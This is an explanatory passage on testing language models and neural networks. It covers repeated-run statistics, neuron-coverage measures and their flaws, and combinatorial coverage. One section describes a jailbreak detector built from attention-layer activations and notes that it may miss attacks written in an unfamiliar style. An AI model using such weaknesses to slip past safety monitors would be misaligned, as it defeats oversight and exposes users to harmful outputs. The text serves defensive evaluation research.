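Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the useful measure when the user can identify a good attempt, for example by running tests on a computer program, and discard the rest. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is more relevant when every attempt has consequences, as when paying invoices. In safety testing, an attacker who can retry needs only one harmful answer, so the developer should care about the chance that the model refuses every time.

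Two models can have the same best score but differ in how consistently they reach it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, ran models three times on the same task. An Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model's scores varied too much for its best score to predict the next one.

### Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero

Testers can make a test repeatable by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the seed, the number from which software computes its random draws. The same seed always gives the same draws. Both methods require a server whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size. A repeatable test helps testers reproduce a failure or check that a change to the surrounding code hasn't changed the model's answers.

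A test made repeatable by fixing the random seed or setting the temperature to zero checks only one of the outputs that users could get. If a model passes with probability 0.9, about nine in ten seeds will give a test that always passes, and the rest will give one that always fails. Rerunning the test with the same seed adds no evidence. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and Llama-3.1-8B tested this way gave a harmful answer to only 1.6 per cent of Angell and colleagues' requests.

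Temperature can also change how capable a system is. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 but 20.4 per cent at zero. For another model, Devstral-2, temperature made no significant difference. A tester who measured only at zero would not know whether temperature affected their model's performance.

The case for testing at temperature zero is stronger if the product also runs at zero, because the test then follows the same path as the product, at least for that exact prompt. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, argues that temperature zero greatly reduces variance even though it doesn't guarantee identical answers. For coding agents, however, Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much between runs at zero as at the recommended temperatures. Length may explain the difference,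 since a translated sentence has far fewer places to diverge than an agent's work on a program. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero at all.

Engineers had trouble with fixed seeds long before language models. *Automated Testing of Stochastic Systems* (Ševčíková, Borning and colleagues, 2006) describes the testing of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow and makes random choices for more than a million households. The developers first ran it with a fixed seed and compared the output with that of the previous version. A harmless change that drew one extra random number would alter the results, and nobody could easily tell whether the new ones were right. The developers gradually weakened the tests until many checked only that the output had the expected number of rows, and bugs got through.

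### Replacing an exact assertion with a statistical one

Ševčíková and colleagues solved the problem by running each test several times and checking the distribution of the results. In one example, 100 simulated households choose among ten locations, five cheap and five expensive. Under the program's formula, each cheap location should attract 14.2 households on average and each expensive one 5.8. The test runs the program five times and calculates a p-value, the probability that a correct program would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. The test fails if the p-value is below a level set in advance, often 0.05.

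The test gave a p-value of 0.65 for the correct program and practically zero when an indexing error left out one of the expensive locations. An earlier version of the test had missed this bug because it checked only the cheap locations, so a statistical test still depends on what its oracle checks.

Language models have no formula that gives the right distribution of answers, so the tester has to set a required pass probability. Suppose that a model should pass a certain test with probability 0.9. The tester runs it a fixed number of times and raises an alarm if there are too few passes. This rule can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm rejects a model that meets the requirement, and a miss accepts one that doesn't. The binomial distribution gives the rates:

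| Runs | Alarm if passes are at most | False alarms (true pass probability 0.9) | Misses (true probability 0.8) | Misses (true probability 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| 20 | 15 | 4% | 63% | 24% |
| 100 | 84 | 4% | 13% | under 0.1% |

With one run, the test will usually accept even the model that passes only 70 per cent of the time. Twenty runs will usually catch a large drop in quality, but catching a small one takes more. In general, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, given the typical variation they measured, detecting a gain of two percentage points on their benchmark takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

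If each of 100 independent tests has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a correct system will set off at least one false alarm in more than 99 per cent of full runs, and developers will learn to ignore the alarms. A rate of 1 per cent per test reduces this to 63 per cent. UrbanSim's developers chose 1 per cent and saw three false alarms in a trial of 1,100 test runs. Lowering the rate makes the tests miss more faults unless the tester also adds runs.

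Testers who can't name a required pass probability can compare the new version with the old one. Suppose the old version passed 20 runs out of 20 and the new one passes 15 out of 20. If the two were equally good, the five failures would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 runs, and the chance of all five falling in the new version's 20 would be 2.4 per cent. Chauvin and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare token probabilities. They pool the measurements from two dates, shuffle them into two groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the original two.

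In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025), Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues distinguish properties that must hold in every run, such as a required file format, from softer ones, such as politeness, that a model might need to satisfy only in most runs. They looked at three popular open-source testing tools and found that none could combine repeated runs of the same input into one verdict. Even with a tool that could, a clean record can mislead, because a model that breaks the format 1 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten runs without an error.

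Testers who raise an alarm only on strong evidence of a fault give the model the benefit of the doubt. If they want grounds for trust, they should instead assume that the model falls short until the results show otherwise. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a model passes a test at least 90 per cent of the time, they need 29 passes in a row, because a model that passes exactly 90 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of doing that. All 29 runs must use the same prompt, and the provider must not change the model between runs.

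## Neuron coverage and the evidence on whether it works

Neuron coverage is the best-known attempt to carry code coverage over to neural networks. Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. For a test suite T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where N is the set of neurons, φ(x, n) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and the vertical bars give the number of members of a set.

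The idea behind neuron coverage is that different neurons respond to different features of the input, so a test suite that activates more neurons has probably tested more of what the network learned. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, trace this to an older assumption in software testing, that more varied inputs make testing more effective. Researchers have since defined about a dozen variants of neuron coverage. All are calculated from activations, without checking whether the network's answer was right.

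### How the threshold decides the result

A small network can show how much depends on the threshold. It takes two numbers, u and v, and has three ReLU neurons: A computes ReLU(u), B computes ReLU(v) and C computes ReLU(u − v). A suite of two tests gives these activations:

| Test | u | v | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

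At a threshold of 0.25, at least one test activates each neuron, so coverage is 100 per cent. At 0.75, the tests activate only neuron B, so coverage is 33 per cent. The network and the tests are the same in both cases, and nothing about the network makes one threshold more correct than the other.

The size of an activation is partly arbitrary. Suppose someone triples the parameters that feed C and divides C's outgoing parameter by three. The network still gives the same output for every input, but C now reaches 0.9, and coverage at the 0.75 threshold doubles to 67 per cent.

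The same thing happens in real language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage that 5,000 texts achieved on models trained to classify them, averaged over several tasks. The models included Llama-2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and BERT and T5, which are much smaller Google models.

| Threshold | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% | 99.1% |
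| 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

A developer who had promised 90 per cent coverage of Llama-2 could keep the promise by picking the lowest threshold. Fixing one threshold for all models would not solve this, because activations vary so much between models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at 0.1 for the smallest of their four models and at 50 for the largest. They found that activations in Llama-2 tend to grow from one block of layers to the next, so a single threshold is easier to reach in later layers.

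Testers must make further choices for language models because a neuron produces a separate activation for every token. Ren and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of a text, which can hide a strong response to a single word. Zhou and colleagues use only the last token of the prompt. Two testers could therefore use the same model, tests and threshold and still report different coverage.

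### Sections, boundaries and rankings

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed several finer measures. For each neuron n they record the lowest and highest activation that the training data produced, low_n and high_n. To calculate k-multisection coverage, they divide this range into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

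Suppose that in the three-neuron network the training activations ran from 0 to 1 for A and C and from 0 to 0.8 for B, and that each range is divided into k = 4 sections. The two tests reach two sections each of A and C but only one of B, because B's activation of 0.9 in test 2 lies outside its range. Coverage is therefore 5 sections out of 12, or 42 per cent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the measure more strictly and counts a neuron as covered only when the tests have reached all its sections, so the same two tests score zero under its definition.

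Under k-multisection coverage, one test can reach at most one section of each neuron's output range, so its score cannot exceed 1/k. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, points out that almost all single tests therefore get the same score. This makes the metric a poor guide to which inputs are worth testing.

Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range, on the theory that unusual activations reveal unusual behaviour. Each neuron has two regions to cover, one below low_n and one above high_n:

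boundary coverage = (outer regions reached) / (2 × |N|)

In the example, the suite reaches only B's upper region, so it scores 1 out of 6, or 17 per cent. No suite could score more than 50 per cent on this network, because the ranges start at zero and a ReLU neuron's output never goes below zero. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so the suite scores 1 out of 3 on that measure.

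Top-k coverage uses rankings instead of thresholds. A neuron is covered if some test puts it among the k most active neurons in its layer:

top-k coverage = |{n in N : n is in the top k of its layer for some x in T}| / |N|

With k = 1, test 1 covers A and test 2 covers B, so coverage is 67 per cent. With k = 3, any single test would cover the whole network.

Sign-sign coverage, from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), adapts MC/DC, the criterion for the most critical aircraft software, to neural networks. To cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, a tester needs two inputs between which both neurons change sign while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. The paper proves that this is a stronger requirement than neuron coverage. It also takes much more computation. Two neighbouring layers of 4,096 neurons contain about 17 million pairs, and two natural texts are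 unlikely to differ in the sign of just one neuron out of 4,096. Ren and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their study because of the computation it requires.

The measures based on training ranges also require finding the range of every neuron, which Zhou and colleagues judged too slow for a large language model because it means running all the training data through the model again. A tester could use a sample of the data, but a smaller sample usually gives narrower ranges. More activations will then fall outside those ranges, and boundary coverage will rise even though the tests are no better.

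### Measuring how surprising an input is

Kim, Feldt and Yoo objected that counting neurons loses information, because an activation just above a threshold counts the same as one far above it. They proposed two versions of an alternative, surprise adequacy, which compares an input's activation trace (all the activations it produces) with the traces of the training data.

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. If α(x) is the trace of input x and x_1 to x_m are the training inputs, then

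f(x) = (1/m) Σ_i K(α(x) − α(x_i))

surprise(x) = −log f(x)

where K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two traces are close together. An input in a region where training traces are ten times rarer has a surprise about 2.3 higher.

The distance-based version suits classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, but not tasks without classes, such as choosing a steering angle. Suppose a network labels a new photograph "cat". Let a be the distance from its trace to the nearest training trace that the network also labels "cat", and let b be the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label. The surprise is a/b. If b is 6, the surprise is 0.5 when a is 3 and 1.5 when a is 9.

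To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into equal buckets and counts the buckets that contain at least one test:

surprise coverage = (buckets containing a test) / (number of buckets)

With four buckets, the two photographs fall into different buckets when U = 2, giving 50 per cent coverage, but share a bucket when U = 8, giving 25 per cent. Kim, Feldt and Yoo acknowledge that surprise, unlike statements or branches, provides no finite list of things to cover, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. A very surprising input may also be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals.

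Surprise worked well for detecting adversarial examples. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used it to train a simple classifier to separate them from ordinary images, and scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random ordinary one. The best results were 100 per cent for handwritten digits and 94.5 per cent for small colour photographs. The method takes a lot of computing resources on large language models because it needs traces for the training data. Zhou and colleagues report that the internal states for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes.

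### A measure without a threshold, and what is wrong with it

NeuraL Coverage (NLC) was meant to avoid arbitrary thresholds. *You Can't See the Forest for Its Trees* (2021), which introduced NLC, lists eight requirements for a coverage measure, such as capturing how the neurons in a layer vary together, and reports that NLC met them all. The paper also reports that NLC correlated with the diversity of a test suite, on both images and text.

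For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activations, the average squared distance from their mean. For a layer with m neurons, it also uses the covariance of each pair, which is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises:

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In the three-neuron example, NLC is about 0.047.

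That number has no maximum, so a tester can't convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC lacks the basic properties of a coverage measure.

Adding tests can also lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is zero and the variance is 100. If the tester adds two tests with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. Adding tests can't lower code coverage, because a new test doesn't undo what earlier ones covered.

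NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring any new test that doesn't raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with ±10 run first, the score is 100 and the software ignores the other two. If the tests with ±5 run first, the score is 25, then rises to 62.5 when the others are added. Kim and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice by shuffling the standard test images for three networks 20 times. For small photographs, the lowest score was 0.84 to 4.22 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. For a larger and more varied set of photographs, the gap was 7.46 to 10.42 per cent.

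Adding up the layers is also a problem because layers with large activations dominate the total. The last layer accounted for more than 89 per cent of the score in every network tested. Adding up the covariances hides which neurons vary together. A layer in which neuron 1 varies with neuron 2, and neuron 2 with neuron 3, can get the same score as one in which neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is independent.

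Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the table of covariances, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. They concede that this would not fix the main defects. The determinant would also be zero for any suite with no more tests than the layer has neurons, which rules out many suites for a large model. Kim and colleagues still think NLC could help a program that generates tests, since such a program only needs a score to maximise. Two of the five critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, devised the rival surprise measures, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

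### Early evidence that coverage finds faults

Ma and colleagues tested their measures by adding adversarial examples to ordinary test data. Coverage rose, and they concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. But adding any inputs can raise these measures and never lowers them. Inozemtseva and Holmes found a similar problem with code coverage, which predicted fault detection much less well when they compared test suites of the same size.

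Studies soon cast doubt on neuron coverage. In 2019, Dong and colleagues published *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, whose title states its conclusion. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and that coverage could even correlate negatively with fault detection. Both studies predate today's large language models, and most of the research concerned image classifiers.

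Researchers disagree about what a good coverage measure should predict. NLC's designers assumed that it should rank test suites by how well they reveal faults, and expected a set containing only adversarial examples to score higher than the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues reply that a suite of edge cases can find many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested, so its coverage should arguably be low. In ordinary software, too, a single test that crashes a program may run very little of its code.

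They also point out that studies of neuron coverage have mostly used adversarial examples as the faults to test with. Developers face many other kinds of fault, including ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong and mistakes in the training setup. A measure that responded well to adversarial examples would still need testing on these other faults.

### The test on transformer language models

Ren and colleagues ran a more careful test on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Lei Ma, one of the researchers, also led the work on *DeepGauge*. They studied six models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama and T5. Four of the six tasks were classification: sorting news stories, judging whether film reviews were positive, deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence followed from another.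 The other two were translation and summarisation.

They chose measures they could compute on a large model in reasonable time: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and causal coverage. Causal coverage uses statistical tests to estimate which connections between neurons the test suite has exercised. Using several thresholds and values of k gave 11 configurations, which they applied to Llama-2, BERT and T5, making 33 cases.

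To find out whether coverage responds to errors or just to new inputs, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made one set of altered copies that the model still classified correctly, which they called noise, and another that it got wrong. The alterations were similar in kind. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" left the answer the same, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. They then added each set to the original texts and measured the rise in coverage. The averages for models that generate text one token at a time, such as Llama, include these:

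| Measure | Rise from noise (percentage points) | Rise from errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Errors raised boundary coverage by 22 points, but harmless misspellings raised it by almost as much. In T5, which combines two kinds of transformer, the misspellings raised it slightly more than the errors did. Neuron coverage at the highest threshold made the clearest distinction between the two in Llama-type models, but in BERT-type models the two rises were nearly equal, at 2.4 and 2.6 points.

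Over all the cases, the extra coverage from errors was only 0.32 per cent according to the paper's abstract. The text also gives 0.28 per cent, and the figure calculated from the published table is about 0.23 percentage points. The difference between errors and noise was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 cases, so coverage does seem to respond a little to errors. But the effect is far too small for a tester to tell from a rise in coverage whether new tests have exposed a fault.

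Coverage did much better at tracking diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small number of them, one of the same size and one larger. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller altered set lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of the 33 cases, and in 18 of another 22 on translation and summarisation. Most of the failures involved NLC or low thresholds, at which coverage was already close to 100 per cent.

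They also compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class raised strong activation coverage from 29.1 to 32.7 per cent, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two classes raised it to 45.1 per cent.

The counts make these results look more impressive than they are. In both experiments, size alone explains part of the expected order, because a larger set of similar texts will usually reach more neurons. Kim and colleagues also dispute the assumption behind the first experiment, which Ren and colleagues took from the original NLC study. Noisy copies of a few images can produce varied activations even when a person can barely see the difference. When Kim and colleagues built such a set from 100 well-chosen images, its activations had nearly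 the same overall distribution as those of the full test set.

A tester may not need activations to measure this kind of diversity. They could count the classes in a suite from its labels and find thousands of near-copies by comparing the texts.

In the last experiment, a program made small random changes to sentences, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and used the variants that raised coverage as starting points for more changes. Each method produced 10,000 variants, and Ren and colleagues counted how many the models got wrong.

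| Method | Variants that caused errors |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 15.89% |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 16.04% |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 18.15% |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 18.01% |
| Guided by all three | 20.45% |

Combining all three measures produced a gain of 4.56 percentage points, which agrees with the abstract. The introduction gives 3.35 per cent, but nothing in the results supports that figure. Neuron coverage alone produced 15 more errors than random changes did, but chance would typically produce a difference of about 50. The gains from the other two measures are too large to be explained by that kind of chance. Some of the improvement might still come from repeatedly changing the same sentence, which could also alter its meaning so that an answer counted as wrong is actually right. For translation and summarisation, guidance made the models' outputs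 somewhat worse than random changes did, but calculating all three measures took about 7,700 seconds.

Ren and colleagues saw similar patterns in small and large models, but their largest was a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Leading models are much bigger, and people mostly use them for open-ended conversations and tasks rather than for sorting reviews.

### Telling jailbreaks from ordinary queries

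The best results for coverage-type signals come from Zhou and colleagues, who asked whether activations can reveal jailbreaks. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and measured neuron coverage in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. Adding 500 paraphrases of earlier queries raised coverage by an average of 3.2 per cent over four models, while adding 500 jailbreaks instead raised it by 15.2 per cent.

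Not every measure could do this. One measure lists the most active neuron in each layer for each query, then counts the different lists. In the attention layers of Llama-2, 1,500 queries produced 1,500 different lists, and 500 paraphrases added almost 500 more. Since nearly every query counted as new, the measure did little more than count the tests.

Zhou and colleagues then built a detector. For each query, it counts the active neurons in the attention layer of every block (12 counts for the smallest model) and passes the counts to a small neural network. They trained this network on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreaks, and tested it on queries it had not seen, including a separate set of ordinary questions and three other collections of attacks. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent on OPT-125M, 93.9 per cent on Llama-2 and 91.7 per cent on Pythia-12B, and 93.61 per cent overall.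 On Llama-2, the best alternative method averaged 76.8 per cent.

Some results were weaker than the average. On Pythia-12B, the detector caught only 77 per cent of one type of attack and wrongly flagged about 18 per cent of the separate set of ordinary questions. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. On Llama-2, the detector caught 97 per cent of the jailbreaks in the main test set and wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of the ordinary queries. If one query in 1,000 were a jailbreak, then among 100,000 queries the detector would catch 97 attacks and raise about 4,400 false alarms.

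It is also unclear what the detector recognises. The ordinary queries and the jailbreaks came from different collections, and jailbreaks often use unusual templates and instructions. The detector worked best on OPT-125M, which has no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass. It may have learned to recognise the style of these attacks, in which case it could miss attacks written in a new style.

### Why detecting unusual inputs doesn't show that testing was sufficient

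A jailbreak detector classifies a single query by whether it looks more like the attacks or the ordinary queries it was trained on. A tester uses an adequacy criterion to judge whether the tests have covered enough to expect the model to do well on inputs that nobody has tried. A good detector doesn't show that the tests are adequate, just as software that is good at spotting unusual payments doesn't show that a bank's auditors have checked enough of the accounts.

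In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the 5,000 original texts covered 100 per cent of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, and BERT classified every one correctly. A developer who used full neuron coverage as a stopping rule would have stopped testing there, having found no failures. Yet Ren and colleagues could make 5,000 slightly altered texts that BERT got wrong. A higher threshold would have kept the developer testing for longer, but harmless misspellings would still have raised coverage almost as much as texts that caused errors.

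When a test of ordinary code passes, it gives some evidence about other inputs that take the same branch, because the program treats them in roughly the same way. But a neuron may respond to both recipes and legal questions, and a good answer about a recipe is little evidence that the legal advice will be good. Coverage might be more meaningful if it counted recognisable features inside the network, or regions of the space of possible inputs, instead of neurons.

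Neuron coverage also doesn't measure whether the model's answer was acceptable. Zhou and colleagues found that it separated attacks from paraphrases best at the last token of the query, before the model had written anything. For a given query, coverage at that token is the same whether the model then refuses or complies. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, as some did in Angell and colleagues' experiment, repeating the request may reveal the failure but will add no coverage at the query's last token, apart from tiny differences due to rounding.

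Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy on new labeled queries. To check an adequacy criterion in a comparable way, they would need test suites of equal size but different coverage, and would measure how often models that passed each suite later failed. Kim and colleagues propose starting with nested suites, each containing all the tests of the one before, and with many kinds of fault, including planted ones. They also suggest reporting coverage separately for each layer, as engineers do for each file of a program.

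Coverage can help testers decide which inputs to examine first when checking answers takes a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues set aside any query that raised coverage by less than the average paraphrase did, and gave priority to the rest. On 500 paraphrases and 500 jailbreaks, this rule sorted between 84 and 91 per cent of the queries correctly, depending on the model. For OPT-125M, however, it set aside 22 per cent of the jailbreaks as redundant, so a tester who checked only the priority queries would have missed them.

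## Measuring a test suite by its inputs and by the faults it catches

Testers can also judge a suite without looking inside the network. They can list the conditions a system will meet and count how many combinations of them the tests include. They can also use the results so far to estimate how often something new would appear, or plant known faults and count how many the tests catch.

### Counting combinations of conditions

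Combinatorial testing starts with an input parameter model, which describes the system's intended use. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines this model as a set of parameters, a finite set of values for each, and any constraints on how the values can combine. Testers often call the parameters factors and the values levels.

O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, suggests factors for a language model that answers questions from a collection of documents. They include whether the question contains a typing error, uses jargon or assumes something false, and whether the documents contain the answer. Treated as yes-or-no factors, these four have 16 combinations, but five tests are enough to cover every pair of levels:

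| Test | Typing error | Jargon | False assumption | Answer in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, which makes the suite a pairwise covering array. More generally, a t-way covering array includes every combination of levels for every choice of t factors.

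The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four levels each have 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations, but only 45 pairs of factors. Each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 pairs of levels to cover. One test covers 45 of these, so at least 16 tests are necessary. The true minimum is higher, because *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 tests as the minimum for just seven four-level factors. *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter, gives 45 tests as sufficient for twenty factors with five levels each. A tester can drop ten factors and replace the fifth level with any of the others, so 45 tests are also enough here.

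With a language model, each test also has to be repeated. Running a test 29 times is enough to support a claim of a 90 per cent pass rate, so 45 tests would take 1,305 runs.

Testers can also measure suites that nobody designed as covering arrays, as Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues propose in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*:

t-way coverage = (t-way combinations in at least one test) / (possible t-way combinations)

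For example, *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft left only about 6 per cent of pairs untested. Open-source tests of the settings for TLS, which encrypts web traffic, covered fewer than half of the pairs and almost no combinations of three or four. The measure restores two useful features of code coverage, a total to measure against and a list of what hasn't been tested.

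### Whether testing pairs is enough

The case for testing small combinations rests on studies of conventional software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and nearly all failures involved no more than six. In a two-factor failure, for example, a program might fail whenever the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, whatever its other inputs. If no failure depends on more than t factors, a t-way covering array will trigger every failure.

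NIST recommends testing combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. With ten factors that each have four levels, covering every four-way combination takes at least 256 tests, and covering every six-way combination takes at least 4,096.

Neural networks may not follow the same rule, because a network combines many numbers at once, whereas a program's branch usually checks a few conditions. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much pairwise testing misses in models that answer questions about photographs. They altered the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 versions in which both the photograph and the wording had changed. Four models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters, answered all 400 versions of 1,500 questions,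 so Wan and Wang knew exactly which failures a smaller suite would miss.

They looked at the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and with each kind of alteration alone. Two Qwen models got 26 to 29 per cent of these questions wrong in at least one of the 400 versions that combined both kinds, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual answers were wrong. A pairwise covering array needs only 25 of the 400 versions, but testing those 25 revealed just 53 to 57 per cent of the affected questions. A tester could therefore report 100 per cent pairwise coverage and miss more than two-fifths of the affected questions.

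Other ways of choosing the 25 tests worked better. Running the strongest alterations first found 65 to 68 per cent of the affected questions, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80 per cent. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90 per cent failed again, so random variation explains few of the failures. Although the alterations were artificial and the answers short, the study directly tested the assumption behind pairwise coverage and found little support for it.

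The percentage also depends heavily on the choice of factors. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each alteration as separate factors, which made four factors and allowed 25 tests to cover every pair. If they had treated each altered photograph as one level of a single factor, and each altered question as one level of a second, there would have been two factors with 20 levels each. The same 25 tests would then have covered 25 of 400 pairs, or 6 per cent.

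### Whether models do worse on missing combinations

A tester can compare two datasets by calculating the share of combinations in one that are absent from the other. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes models that recognised aircraft in overhead images. A model trained on images of Southern California did worse on Northern California, but one trained on the north did not do worse on the south. The northern images covered 10 per cent more of the southern combinations than the southern images did of the northern ones. This fits the idea that models do worse on combinations missing from their training data, though the two regions may differ in many other ways. In an experiment on altered images of handwritten digits, a model also did better when its training data had included all the combinations in the test image.

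Lanus and Freeman illustrate the coverage calculation with a dataset that describes an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl by whether they have hair, whether they bear live young, and whether they live in the ocean or the woods. The dataset contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of attribute values, so its coverage is 83 per cent. The two missing pairs are having hair but not bearing live young, which describes the platypus, and living in the ocean but not bearing live young, which describes most fish. Coverage gives these gaps equal weight, although people ask about fish far more often. Weighting the gaps by how often users will meet them requires an operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in use.

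*TestifAI* (2026) adds that combinatorial methods for neural networks have focused on producing varied tests rather than on predicting how combined conditions affect a model's behaviour. Even a well-chosen covering array therefore doesn't show how the model will behave under the combinations it leaves out.

### Learning the factors from data

Many inputs don't come with a list of factors. Dola and colleagues learn one with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each input into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the input from them. Each of these numbers is a dimension of what is called the latent space, and each dimension can serve as a factor. For one set of simple 4,096-pixel pictures, an autoencoder learned six dimensions. Five corresponded roughly to the object's horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the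 sixth carried no information.

To calculate coverage, Dola and colleagues first discard test inputs that look unlike the training data, then encode the rest. They ignore dimensions of the encoding that carry no information and divide the others into intervals. They then count the combinations of intervals that the tests reach and divide by the number that realistic inputs could reach. The developer decides how much of the realistic input space to include in that second number, perhaps 95 per cent for an ordinary product and 99.999 per cent for a critical one. Dola and colleagues found that test suites with higher coverage tended to contain more inputs that revealed faults.

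Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, use a simpler version that counts whole cells of the latent space. With d dimensions, each divided into k intervals,

coverage = (cells containing at least one test) / k^d

In their illustration, two dimensions with ten intervals each make 100 cells, and 45 images of handwritten digits, deliberately chosen to exclude 2s and 6s, fell into 34 of them. The decoder could turn empty cells back into sample images, which showed that these digits were missing. A tester who finds an uncovered neuron has no comparable way to see which inputs are missing.

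Byun and colleagues divided each of seven dimensions into five or six intervals, giving 78,125 or 279,936 cells. They limited each suite to 10,000 tests, so no suite could cover more than 13 per cent of the cells. To build a suite, they went through a large pool of tests in random order and kept each one that reached a new cell. They then compared these suites with randomly chosen ones.

On three networks that steered a car, 31 to 65 per cent of the selected tests revealed failures, compared with 16 to 17 per cent of the random ones. On handwritten digits, 7 to 8 per cent of the selected tests revealed failures, compared with 11 to 12 per cent of the random ones. Learned input coverage can help find failures, but a tester cannot assume that it will help on a new task.

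### Comparing benchmarks with what people ask

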